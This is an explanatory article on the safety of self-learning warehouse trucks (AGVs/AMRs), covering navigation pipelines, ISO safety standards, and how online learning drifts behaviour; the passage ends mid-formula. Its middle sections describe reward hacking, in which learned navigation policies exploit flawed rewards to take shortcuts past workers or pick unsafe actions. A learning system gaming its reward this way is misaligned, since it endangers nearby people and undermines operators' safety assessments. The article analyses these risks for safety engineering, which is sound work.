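# Self-optimising automated guided vehicles: the safety of navigation that changes after deployment

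## How driverless trucks navigate and which parts can learn

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) is a driverless vehicle that carries goods in a workplace, traditionally along fixed routes. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) does the same job but plans its own path around obstacles. Both share factory and warehouse floors with people and can be heavy enough to injure someone at less than walking pace. Manufacturers therefore assess the risk before they deliver a vehicle, and assume it will keep behaving as it did during the assessment.

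A self-optimising vehicle weakens that assumption because it changes how it drives, using data from its own work or from a whole fleet to drive better. How much this change matters for safety depends on which part of the vehicle learns, when the learning takes effect, and what can still stop the vehicle if a learned command is bad.

The names AGV and AMR overlap in everyday use. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard ISO 3691-4, covers both as driverless industrial trucks, and EVS's *prEN ISO 3691-4* (2026), the draft of its next edition, keeps them together. VDMA's *Marking of Automated Guided Vehicles/Transport Systems* (2022), a guide from the German machinery builders' association, uses "AGV" for either. The technical difference still matters when judging risk. An engineer can see everywhere a wire-guided AGV can go by walking its route, but can only mark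 out the area in which an AMR may move, not the path it will take on a given day.

### One delivery, from the order to the wheels

Suppose a pallet has to go from the loading dock to an assembly station. The plant's warehouse software issues the order, and a fleet manager, the program that assigns jobs and regulates traffic, gives it to a free vehicle. The vehicle's own navigation system then takes over. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026), a study by the robot maker Idealworks and the chip company NVIDIA, describes the usual navigation system as a chain of separate modules.

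The vehicle first localises itself by comparing a stored map of the building with its current sensor measurements, typically laser distances to walls, racks and columns. Its estimated pose, $(x, y, \theta)$, is the position and heading at which the measurements best fit the map. Any error in this estimate passes into every later step.

The global planner then computes a route. It can work on a costmap, a grid of the floor in which each cell has a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Occupied cells are forbidden, cells within a distance of them called the inflation radius have high numbers, and open floor has low numbers. The planner searches for the sequence of cells with the lowest total.

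The local planner follows that route and copes with whatever the map did not contain, such as a parked trolley. One long-established method, the dynamic window approach, goes through the speeds and turn rates that the vehicle can reach in the next moment, projects each one a short way ahead, discards those that would end in a collision and scores the rest. In simplified form the score is

$$\text{score}(v,\omega) = \alpha \cdot \text{heading} + \beta \cdot \text{clearance} + \gamma \cdot \text{speed}$$

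where $v$ is the forward speed, $\omega$ the turn rate, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights that an engineer has chosen. The pair with the highest score becomes the command, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

The motor controller turns the commanded forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ into wheel speeds. On a vehicle with two driven wheels a distance $b$ apart, the left wheel runs at $v - \omega b/2$ and the right at $v + \omega b/2$. For example, if $v$ is 1.0 m/s, $\omega$ is 0.5 radians per second and $b$ is 0.6 m, the left wheel runs at 0.85 m/s and the right at 1.15 m/s, so the truck curves to the left.

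A navigation policy is the rule, programmed or learned, that turns what the vehicle senses into a route, speed or steering command. The chain above is a programmed policy.

### The system that can overrule navigation

A second system runs alongside this chain and plays no part in choosing the route. Misuraca's master's thesis *Design, evaluation and possible alternatives for AGV safety systems*, which grew out of work at an AGV builder in 2019, describes it simply as an input, a logic unit and an output. The input is usually a safety laser scanner that monitors a protective field, the area in which any detected object makes the vehicle stop. The logic unit evaluates the scanner's signal, and the output is typically a relay that cuts the current to the motor drive. This protective stop takes effect whatever the navigation software is commanding.

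Stopping for a person is a safety function, meaning a control function whose failure would immediately increase risk. Misuraca counts at least three safety functions on most AGVs: stopping when someone presses the emergency button, stopping when the laser scanner detects an obstacle, and switching to a larger or smaller protective field as the speed changes. Finding the shortest route is not a safety function, because a failure would only delay the pallet.

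The standard ISO 13849-1 grades how reliably a safety function must work, from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. According to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, a designer finds the required level by asking whether the likely injury is irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. For an AGV that might run into someone, Misuraca answers that the injury can be serious, exposure is frequent and avoidance is possible under some conditions, so each of the three functions requires PL d.

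PL d corresponds to an average probability of dangerous failure of at least $10^{-7}$ and less than $10^{-6}$ per hour. A hypothetical fleet of 100 trucks running around the clock accumulates 876,000 hours a year, so for any one safety function at PL d, the fleet should have between about 0.09 and 0.9 dangerous failures a year. Such a failure can cause an accident only if someone is in the way while the function is out of order.

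The grade also sets requirements for software and for behaviour under faults, but these apply only to the safety function. They do not cover how often the navigation policy drives a truck so close to a person that the protective stop has to act. Learning can raise or lower that frequency without altering the scanner, the relay or their PL.

### What the manufacturer assesses, and who certifies it

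According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 3691-4 requires manufacturers to identify their product's hazards and assess the risks. Hauke and colleagues describe this process for machinery in general. The manufacturer first defines the machine's limits, which cover its space, lifetime, intended use in every operating mode and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Within those limits, it lists the hazards and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of harm. It removes the hazards it can by design, guards against those that remain, and relies on instructions and warnings last. For each safety function, engineers then verify that the achieved performance level (PL) is at least the required one, and validate that the function meets its specification.

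Some of the work can only happen at the customer's site. ISO treats the condition of the operating zone as a significant influence on safety, and a mandatory annex covers how to prepare the zone. The standard distinguishes a confined zone, which is enclosed to keep everyone out, from a restricted zone, which is enclosed to keep unauthorised people out. It also has clauses on testing the detection of people, testing stability and putting the truck into service. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, describes the standard as a procedure for both manufacturers and operators, because the system includes the vehicles and the plant around them.

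Together these steps define the assessed behaviour, the range of behaviour and operating conditions that the risk assessment and tests covered. It is commonly called "certified behaviour", but that term is loose because it suggests an independent examiner. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, requires no independent examination for machines outside the list in its Annex IV. The manufacturer carries out internal checks, keeps a technical file, draws up the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking itself. It may do the same for a listed machine if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that carry a legal presumption of conformity. Otherwise, a listed machine needs type-examination or an approved quality assurance system. The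 directive does use the verb "certify", but for what the manufacturer or its representative does.

VDMA explains that the declaration states the machine's compliance at the time the manufacturer placed it on the market or put it into service, and that afterwards it has only "historical" value. If a truck has changed its driving since then, its declaration still describes the truck as delivered.

### How a navigation policy learns

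Programmed navigation changes when an engineer edits it. In a learned policy the behaviour depends on numerical parameters, often millions of them, which a training procedure adjusts to data. In imitation learning the procedure adjusts them until the output resembles recorded demonstrations, for instance those of an existing planner. A predictive model learns in a similar way from records of what happened next. Reinforcement learning needs no record of the right answer. The designer supplies a reward, a number that scores what happens after each action, and the procedure searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

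$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (unrelated to the planner's weight above) is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An invented example shows how the choice of reward affects the route a truck learns. A truck can reach its station by a wide aisle in 60 seconds or by a narrow one in 45. In the narrow aisle, one trip in ten meets a picker and loses 20 seconds to a protective stop. The designer gives 100 points for a delivery and subtracts one point per second, without discounting. The wide aisle then scores 40 points, and the narrow one scores on average $100 - 45 - 0.1 \times 20 = 53$. A truck trained on this reward therefore learns to take the narrow aisle, even though it sometimes meets pickers there.

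If the designer also deducts 200 points for every protective stop, the narrow aisle's value falls to 33 points and the truck keeps to the wide one. But in a quiet month, when only one trip in twenty meets a picker, the narrow aisle is worth 44 points and the truck returns to it. The route changes because the data changed, even though nobody has edited the program or the reward.

The policy has to estimate such values from its trips. A simple rule moves the old estimate $Q$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the latest result:

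$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(G - Q)$$

Under the first reward, with $\eta = 0.1$ and an estimate of 53 for the narrow aisle, one trip with a protective stop earns 35 points and lowers the estimate to 51.2. A truck that always takes the route with the best current estimate gets no data on whether another route has improved, so learning systems also explore, occasionally choosing an action that does not have the best estimate. On a warehouse floor, this means that a loaded truck sometimes does something that is inferior according to its own records, whereas a bad exploratory action in a simulator only wastes computing time.

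Learning in a working fleet is a loop. The vehicles log what they sensed, what they did and what happened as a result. A training procedure updates the parameters from these logs. The vehicles then run with the new parameters, so the next logs record behaviour that the update has changed.

### Four places where learning can enter

**Maps and cost layers.** An ordinary costmap marks cells as occupied while a trolley stands in the aisle and clears them once it has gone, which is perception, not learning. A learned cost layer retains information from past operation. For example, it might add a cost to each cell in proportion to how often vehicles have met people there at that hour. It uses logs of positions, detections and stops to update the numbers on the map, without changing the planner's code. It could change after every trip or once a night. It would address a weakness that Abi Hana and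 colleagues see in conventional navigation, which represents an obstacle as an occupied cell with no indication of what it is or how it will move.

Engineers set the local planner's parameters, including cost weights, inflation radii, speed and acceleration limits, and the manoeuvres a stuck vehicle uses to free itself. They have to retune these for each new robot shape, drive and site layout, and Abi Hana and colleagues write that this work becomes a dominant cost of deployment as fleets grow. A learning procedure could take over the retuning, using trip times, stops and passing distances as data. It would change only a few numbers, perhaps once per site or perhaps continuously.

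Adjusting a few weights can change how closely and how fast a truck passes a bystander. Suppose, again with invented scores, that the local planner can pass a person widely and slowly (clearance 0.9, speed 0.5) or closely and fast (clearance 0.5, speed 0.8), and that the heading is equally good either way. With both weights at 1, the planner chooses the wide pass, which scores 1.4 against 1.3. If tuning for shorter trips raises the speed weight to 1.5, the planner chooses the close pass, which scores 1.7 against 1.65.

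**Route choice and fleet traffic.** Here the learned models cover the whole fleet rather than a single vehicle. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) presents models trained on production data from the company's warehouses. They use each robot's position, heading, goal and load, on a floor represented as a network of locations, to predict the robots' next states or actions (drive on, rotate, load, unload or wait). The most accurate of the four designs has 97 million parameters and was trained on about five million robot-hours of data. Amazon Robotics tested its predictions over 60 seconds, using seven days of data from seven floors held out of training. The predicted paths were on average 8.68 metres from the true ones, after an alignment that discounts differences in timing, and the predicted share of travel time lost to congestion was off by 3.4 per cent. An error of several metres is tolerable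 in a traffic forecast but too large for avoiding a person.

A forecast of this kind can feed decisions about which truck goes where and when. Amazon Robotics reports that other researchers use learned models to guide a conventional search for collision-free routes, for instance by weighting the connections between locations. Both uses change how traffic is distributed over the floor, but they need not change how each truck brakes. In VDMA's example of several AGVs under one fleet manager, with no safety link between them, each vehicle counts as a separate machine with its own safety strategy. A learned fleet manager in that arrangement would leave every truck's protective stop unchanged, but it could send many more trucks past a particular workplace.

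**The policy that issues speed and steering commands.** This is the deepest intervention, since the learned model takes over the local planner's job. In the system that Abi Hana and colleagues tested, a base policy called X-Mobility takes in camera images, route information and the robot's own state and puts out velocity commands. NVIDIA trained it in two stages: first a model of how the surroundings look and change, from random exploration, then the driving itself, by imitation of a conventional planner. A second component, COMPASS, leaves the base policy untouched and uses reinforcement learning in simulation to add the corrections that a particular robot body needs. In effect the command is a sum:

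$$u = u_{\text{base}}(s) + \Delta u(s)$$

where $s$ is the sensed situation and only $\Delta u$ changes in this second round of training. COMPASS cannot plan the way to distant or hidden goals by itself, so a conventional global planner supplies the route.

An engineer can work out what a speed weight of 1.5 does by reading it, but can't do the same for the parameters of a network that maps images to velocities, so evidence about the network's behaviour has to come mostly from running it. Adapting the network to a new building means more training, and each round produces a new policy.

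### Frozen policies, offline updates and online learning

A frozen policy is a learned policy whose parameters no longer change in operation. It still reacts to its surroundings and may meet situations that its training didn't include, but the rule that turns inputs into commands stays the same. The policy that engineers test is therefore the same one that later drives the truck.

In an offline update, the developer retrains the policy away from the working vehicle and then installs the new version. The policy stays fixed until the next update. Each version may differ from the last in ways nobody intended, but the developer can test it and compare it with its predecessor before the vehicle uses it, and can restore the old version if necessary. Updates may be a year apart or only a night. A shorter interval leaves less time for testing, but the developer can still test each version before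 the vehicle uses it.

With online learning, the policy changes from the vehicle's own experience while it works, and a new parameter value can affect how the truck moves before anyone has examined it. Two trucks that left the factory identical may drive differently after a month in different aisles. If the learning method explores by trying new actions, it tries some of them on the shared floor.

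Any of these modes can be used in any of the four places. A vehicle might learn a cost layer online while running a frozen command policy. A command policy that retrains online has the most influence over the vehicle's movements, but a modest cost layer that updates after every trip is also learning online, and it can send a truck into an aisle where it never used to go.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

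Amazon says that it has deployed a learned model, DeepFleet, to manage fleet traffic. Its announcement said that the model "will coordinate" the movements of a million robots in more than 300 facilities and cut their travel time by 10 per cent. Francis (2025), in *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*, dated the news to 1 July 2025 and called the gain "expected". Amazon Robotics is more cautious in its technical paper, *DeepFleet*. It lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as uses that the models are designed to support, and writes that it "eventually" hopes to take what they learn beyond simulation. The paper is good evidence that the models can predict traffic from production data, but only the company's word supports the claims that they now direct traffic and will cut travel time by 10 per cent.

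Amazon also describes DeepFleet as AI that "learns and improves over time". This could equally mean periodic retraining on accumulated logs or continuous change during operation, and Amazon does not specify which in the announcement. Either way, the description applies to fleet coordination. Amazon names one robot, Proteus, as able to move around employees in open areas, but does not claim that Proteus learns to drive while in operation.

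The Idealworks study shows how one manufacturer handled driving in 2026. The company's production vehicle, the iw.hub, uses a proprietary laser-based system with a global and a local planner. The learned policies drove the same vehicle in the company's research and development centre, where the best of them reached its goal in 91.7 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent for the production system. Abi Hana and colleagues trained the policies entirely in simulation beforehand, and the vehicle ran the finished policies on its onboard computer. They are therefore frozen policies with offline updates, and are still at the research stage.

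The two companies' publications establish offline learning, from logs for fleet traffic and from simulation for speed and steering. Neither company documents a product that learns to drive online, while operating among workers.

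## How learning takes a vehicle outside its assessed behaviour

A vehicle leaves its assessed behaviour when its navigation policy changes, or when the site changes while the policy stays the same. Learning changes the policy directly, and it can also respond to site changes in ways that nobody assessed. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from simulators and research robots.

### Four clear trips and a new route

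A small change in a vehicle's value estimates can take it outside its assessed behaviour, as this invented example shows. A truck carries pallets between two stations through aisle A or aisle B. Aisle A takes 60 seconds and has no pedestrians. Aisle B takes 50 seconds but runs past a packing station, where one trip in ten loses 30 seconds to a protective stop. The risk assessment assumed that the truck would almost always use A. The reward is minus the travel time in seconds, and the truck starts with value estimates of −60 for A and −65 for B, so it prefers A.

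Now and then the truck explores by taking B. Suppose that its first four trial trips meet nobody, which has a probability of $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent. With a learning rate of 0.1, each trip moves the estimate for B a tenth of the way towards −50:

$$-65 \rightarrow -63.5 \rightarrow -62.15 \rightarrow -60.94 \rightarrow -59.84$$

Route B now has the better estimate, so it becomes the usual route. If the truck makes 200 trips a day and explores on 2 per cent of them, the change takes one day.

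A protective stop on the next trip would lower the estimate to −61.9 and send the truck back to A until it explored again. But B's true average is $50 + 0.1 \times 30 = 53$ seconds, so over time the estimate settles around −53. From there, three stops in a row are needed to push it below −60, and a single clear trial trip then restores it, so the change to B lasts. No component has failed, but the truck now makes about 20 protective stops a day at the packing station, where the assessment assumed almost none. The fleet's statistics show the change as a 12 per cent reduction in travel time.

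### Rewards that leave out a hazard

The reward in this example counts a protective stop as 30 lost seconds and has no term for the person in the way. Deducting more than 70 points per stop would have kept the truck in A, but the designer would have had to know about the packing station to choose that figure.

When a learning system finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, researchers call it reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward is flawed from cases in which the training environment has a bug or a missing constraint. The truck in aisle B had a flawed reward. If a truck learned to drive through a rack because the simulator allowed it, the fault would be in the training environment.

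The rewards in navigation research are often short. *COLSON* (2025), on robots that drive among pedestrians, takes this one from earlier work:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (collision)} \\ -0.1 + d/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{on reaching the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest distance in metres between the robot and a pedestrian. The penalty vanishes at 0.2 metres, so passing someone at 0.21 metres scores the same as passing at 2 metres. The formula does not include speed, so a loaded truck that learned from this reward alone would not be rewarded for slowing down beside a picker.

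A navigation policy can improve while an omission in its reward persists. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a navigation policy learned by imitation, then tested both versions on a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor and a cluttered office. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 14 of 20 runs and the original in 10, a difference that could be due to chance. But the fine-tuned policy sometimes steered the robot under a table that was too low for it, and the researchers suggest adding a reward term that penalises paths with little clearance. The original policy also had a clearance problem, with gaps between chairs. A comparable industrial failure would be a truck learning to take a shortcut under a conveyor that is too low for its load.

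A reward may penalise a hazard without capturing the safety requirement. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery vehicle that had to spend no more than 20 time steps per trip in unsafe zones. Their reward deducted 0.1 for being in such a zone, which discouraged time spent there but set no limit on it. In 500 trials with random starting positions, the vehicle averaged 15.51 steps in the zones. In 250 trials that started close to an obstacle, it averaged 23.48, and its success rate fell from 60.8 to 57.6 per cent, below the required 60. The same policy therefore met these requirements across the whole site but failed them in one part of it. Imrie and colleagues also point out that a vehicle might maximise its reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous with some loads.

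Raising the collision penalty alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a simulated robot had to press a button. When the researchers sharply increased the penalty, the policies from an established training method avoided the object altogether. A truck with such a policy might stand still whenever anyone was nearby, and for the operator the lost deliveries would probably outweigh the gain in safety.

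Comparing more actions in search of a high score can also lead a robot to choose one that was scored wrongly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined robots that generate $N$ candidate actions, predict the outcome of each and carry out the best. Such a robot can choose an unsafe action because the task score outweighs the safety penalty, even if every prediction is correct, or because the prediction misses the danger. In simulation, a robot that rejected every action it predicted to be unsafe still chose more unsafe actions as $N$ grew. It almost never completed the task safely with imperfect predictions, but did so 100 per cent of the time with perfect ones. By the same logic, a planner that compares a thousand paths has more chances to find one whose danger it has underestimated than a planner that compares ten.

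An engineer may not be able to tell from the behaviour alone whether the reward is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching demonstration, gave a simulated agent a reward for falling into a pit. When the reward was +20 points, heading for the pit was the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. At +5 it was not the best policy, but an agent with too little training headed for the pit anyway. The remedy is to change the reward in the first case and to train the agent more in the second.

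### Exploration on a working floor

Exploration is designed to take a vehicle outside its assessed behaviour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery vehicle trained in the main corridor of a warehouse. The vehicle identifies a rarely used shortcut as highly rewarding, and its internal model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the training data did not include the forklifts that drive there.

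A working policy can also fail because it overrates unfamiliar actions. In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) first trained a simulated robot to imitate demonstrations, then let it learn mainly from its own trials from episode 60. One version used an ordinary neural network as its critic, the component that estimates how good an action will be. Its success rate began to fall about 40 episodes after the switch, and training eventually collapsed. Qin and Zhao attribute this to the demonstrations, which contained mostly good actions, so the network overestimated the value of other actions. A fuzzy critic, made of many local rules with low starting values for unfamiliar actions, kept improving. They compared the critics only on the easiest of their four tasks. The delay still matters for anyone planning a trial period,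 because a check 30 episodes after the switch would have found nothing wrong.

A learning policy can keep trying new actions even when exploration is turned off. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on Atari video games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of all situations. These changes produced enough exploration that deliberate random actions could become unnecessary. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that an update on one batch of data also shifts the network's outputs for situations outside that batch. The 10 per cent figure comes from video games and may be quite different for trucks, but an operator who sets the exploration rate to zero and leaves online learning running should still expect the truck to take some actions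 it has never taken before.

In *SELFI*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot's policy online in several real environments. They reported better collision avoidance and, from a user study, more considerate behaviour. The robot learned to react earlier to pedestrians and to avoid small or transparent objects, which are changes to the original policy that a safety engineer would welcome.

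Such experiments usually have safeguards, however. Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2024), in *LiReN*, put a supervising program around their continually learning robot, with keep-out zones and a recovery behaviour. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), a person steps in during training and demonstrates the right action. The safeguards also have to change with the policy, because fixed rules for when to intervene can stop fitting a robot whose competence is changing (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *UniIntervene++*). Good results under this kind of supervision are weak evidence of how a truck will behave when it explores on a night shift with nobody watching it.

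### Data from a floor that has since changed

In another invented case, a plant moves its packing station from aisle B to aisle A over a weekend. The trucks have a learned cost layer that records where they have met people. On Monday the layer still marks B as busy and A as empty, so it sends the trucks past the new packing station. A frozen policy can also be wrong about a changed site, but here the stored experience directs traffic towards the people.

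*EvoNav-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of outdated memory in simulated homes. A robot had to find three to five objects one after another. Between searches, the simulator had a 50% chance of moving objects in a room out of the robot's sight. The main test covered 365 searches in 90 homes. Three of the strategies tested differ in what the robot does with its record of where objects are. The table gives their success rates when the robot relied on image-recognition software.

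| Treatment of the stored record | Target had not moved | Target had moved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 50.0% | 29.4% |
| Erase it before each search | 49.4% | 44.0% |
| Check the remembered place and correct the record | 47.9% | 52.3% |

Keeping the old record lowered performance by about 20 percentage points when the target had moved. In a separate test, in which the simulator supplied perfect object labels, every strategy that kept a record did better than erasing it in homes where nothing had moved, but lost much more performance when something had.

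Wang and colleagues count failed searches, not collisions, and the homes in their study contain no moving people. Their best remedy is also harder to apply on a factory floor, because checking can put people at risk there. A home robot that checks an outdated record wastes a short trip, but a truck that checks whether an aisle has become busy has to drive its load past anyone now working there.

People's habits can change even if the building doesn't, for instance when temporary staff arrive for the Christmas peak. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger!*, note that learned navigation among people tends to get worse in unfamiliar situations, because it depends on representative training data. In training, they added pedestrians who deviated from the usual model, and gave the policy estimates of how unpredictable each pedestrian was. The new policy had 82 per cent fewer collisions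 than the original, with similar travel times. A manufacturer could take the same precaution before delivery, but only for the kinds of deviation it can think of.

### Forgetting rarely used skills

A learned policy uses the same parameters in every situation it handles. An update that improves the policy on recent data also changes parameters it uses in other situations, so older skills can deteriorate, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

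Rarely used skills are the most at risk from further learning. Suppose a truck has to reverse out of a blocked dead end on one trip in 5,000, or once every 25 days at 200 trips a day. If the training procedure uses the latest 2,000 trips, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them includes the manoeuvre. An update could then spoil the manoeuvre without performing any worse on the training data.

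Qin and Zhao tested forgetting directly. Their simulated robot, which sensed its surroundings through 90 laser readings, had to reach targets in four layouts, each with more obstacles than the last. It trained for 300 episodes in the first layout and 1,000 in each of the others. The table shows its success rate in each of the first three layouts, immediately after training in that layout and again after training in the fourth, averaged over five runs.

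| Learning method | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 91% → 75% | 79% → 43% | 78% → 42% |
| Protects important parameters (EWC) | 75% → 55% | 91% → 50% | 78% → 62% |
| Protects important parameters (SI) | 93% → 72% | 87% → 56% | 81% → 71% |
| Qin and Zhao's combined method | 95% → 100% | 88% → 94% | 82% → 90% |

The two methods in the middle rows make it costly to change parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. In simplified form they add a penalty to the training objective:

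$$L = c \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a parameter, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ its value after the earlier task, $\Omega_i$ its estimated importance for that task and $c$ the strength of the protection. Qin and Zhao's method combines such a penalty with guidance from demonstrations and with replay, which mixes stored successes from earlier layouts into the new training data.

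Without protection, most of the forgetting happened in the fourth round of training. Success in the first layout was 91 per cent after the first round, 91 after the second, 90 after the third and 75 after the fourth. Anyone who had judged the procedure by the first three rounds would have seen almost no loss and had no warning of the drop in the fourth.

The good result in the bottom row came from layouts that arrived one at a time with clear boundaries between them, so the learner could set aside examples of each. A vehicle in a warehouse gets no such signal when the season for icy loading ramps ends. Qin and Zhao also had a real robot drive to ten target points in two small test areas, but it used the finished policy, so the trial did not test learning on the robot.

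Forgetting also occurs with data from physical robots. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when researchers fine-tuned robot models on successive sets of real demonstrations. Replay helped only with suitable settings. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), how forgetting relates to task similarity has not been quantified in reinforcement learning, so an engineer cannot yet calculate how much a vehicle will forget from how much a new hall differs from the old one. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the field's real-world use as still at an early stage, although mobile-robot navigation is one of its most studied tasks.

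Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *APPLI*, warn that when engineers retune a conventional planner's speed limit or inflation radius for one difficult spot, they may spoil its performance where it used to work well. Their system learns several sets of parameters and switches between them according to a measure of confidence, so the old settings remain available. Online learning carries a similar risk, but it can retune the planner every day without an engineer deciding to do so.

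### Trucks and workers that respond to one another

Each policy update can change the situations a vehicle meets afterwards, as *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes for autonomous driving. When several vehicles learn on the same floor, an update to one also changes the data the others learn from.

In another example with invented numbers, ten trucks can use either of two aisles. An aisle takes 40 seconds plus 2 seconds for every truck that uses it. On Monday all ten use the first aisle and need 60 seconds, while a single trial trip through the second takes 42. Overnight, each truck updates its estimates and switches. On Tuesday all ten use the second aisle and again need 60 seconds, and the first is now faster. Each update was correct for the previous day's traffic but became wrong because all the trucks switched together. An even split would take 50 seconds, but trucks that react separately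 to the same data may never reach it, and anyone working in either aisle encounters no trucks one day and all ten the next.

Delgrange writes that systems of several agents that learn purely from reward often show unstable or undesired behaviour. But a learned policy can also ease congestion. In a simulated warehouse in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), congestion began to build up around planning step 30 under a method without learning, and performance then declined rapidly. The congestion eased when the researchers switched to a learned policy that decides which robots plan first, although they had not trained it to clear a blocked floor. This policy set priorities for the whole fleet, so the result doesn't show what happens when trucks learn separately.

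Large fleets add problems of timing and communication. *HiRAD* (2026), on routing AGVs in warehouses, reports that trucks get out of control in practice when computing their next moves takes longer than carrying them out. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) had each group of robots estimate the information it missed when a connection failed. Together with a safety filter, this kept the robots safe in the simulated scenarios they tested. If the other robots kept learning, though, these estimates could be based on outdated driving behaviour.

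Workers can create a similar feedback loop. If the trucks learn to brake early for people at the packing station, the packers might notice and begin to step out in front of them. The trucks would then record more delays there, the learned cost layer would penalise that aisle more heavily, and traffic would move to another aisle, where people are not used to trucks and the trucks have little data on people. This is a conjecture based on how the learning works, and confirming it would take a study that follows the same workers and trucks for weeks. Pohland and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would matter, since policies that had learned from ordinary pedestrians performed poorly around unusual ones.

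### Why a small change in the policy can matter

Suppose that an update leaves a policy almost as it was, and the new version differs from the old in one decision out of 1,000. A truck that takes ten decisions a second makes 600 on a one-minute trip. If the differences occur independently, the share of trips with at least one different decision is

$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 0.45$$

or about 90 of 200 trips a day. On a long trip, near-identity from one decision to the next does not add up to near-identity of the whole.

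The calculation assumes that differing decisions are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster, because a truck senses nearly the same thing from one tenth of a second to the next. The share of trips containing any differing decisions is only about 3 per cent if they come in runs of 20, but can reach 60 per cent if each is a single decision at the same junction.

One changed decision can also lead to others, because it puts the truck in a slightly different place and its later decisions then start from different inputs. Comparing the policies on recordings from the old one misses this effect, because the recordings cover only places the truck went under the old policy. In the two-aisle example, changing only the choice at the entrance was enough to route the rest of the trip past the packing station.

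None of this gives a probability of injury. Most of the different decisions may be as minor as driving at 0.52 metres per second instead of 0.50. With 600 decisions on each of 200 trips, the truck makes about 120 different decisions a day. If one in 1,000 of those brought it dangerously close to someone, this would happen about every eight days. If it were one in a million, it would happen about once in 23 years. The update might also remove dangerous decisions that the old policy made. The 45 per cent is therefore a reason to examine the new version before release, and the examination has to find out how the truck behaves near people when its decisions differ.

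### Harmless and hazardous departures

The questions about injury, exposure and avoidance that determine a required performance level also help to sort departures from assessed behaviour. A truck that switches between two equally empty aisles, or accelerates more smoothly, changes none of the answers. The robot in *SELFI* learned to react earlier to pedestrians, which made avoidance easier. Its new behaviour should not be treated as a danger simply because it is new, but tests of the original policy did not cover it, so someone would still have to confirm the benefit.

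The move to aisle B increases people's exposure to the truck. The safety function works at each of the 20 daily stops, but the truck now depends on it in an aisle that the assessment assumed would be empty. A truck that learns to pass people faster and closer can injure them more severely and leave them less time to step aside. A truck that forgets how to reverse out of a dead end may only have to wait for help, but if the dead end is also an escape route, the truck could block people's escape.

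Which category a departure falls into can depend on the circumstances. Always driving in reverse may be harmless for an empty truck with scanners at both ends but dangerous for one with an unstable load. The move to aisle B would not count as a departure if the risk assessment had covered regular traffic past the packing station. A manufacturer that expects its trucks to learn can therefore assess every route they could take, at the highest speed and heaviest pedestrian traffic it intends to allow, rather than only the routes they usually take when new.

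## What the protective stop system guarantees and what it misses

Industry usually lets the navigation software change but keeps the separate safety system of scanner, controller and brakes fixed. Engineers can place this system at a much lower level of control than the navigation software. On the prototype robot in *An indoor DSO-based ceiling-vision odometry system for indoor industrial environments* (2024), the wheel microcontrollers handle reactions to obstacles, so retraining a policy on the main computer would not change those reactions.

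### From the laser scan to the brakes

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane and compares the distance it measures in each direction with the stored boundary of the protective field. If an object is closer than the boundary, the scanner switches off two separate output signals. The safety controller then cuts the drive and applies the brakes. Because there are two signals, the truck can still stop if one connection is faulty.

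The field has to be longer than the distance the truck needs to stop. The sensor maker SICK gives the sum in SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025):

$$S_L = S_A + Z_G + Z_R + Z_F + Z_B$$

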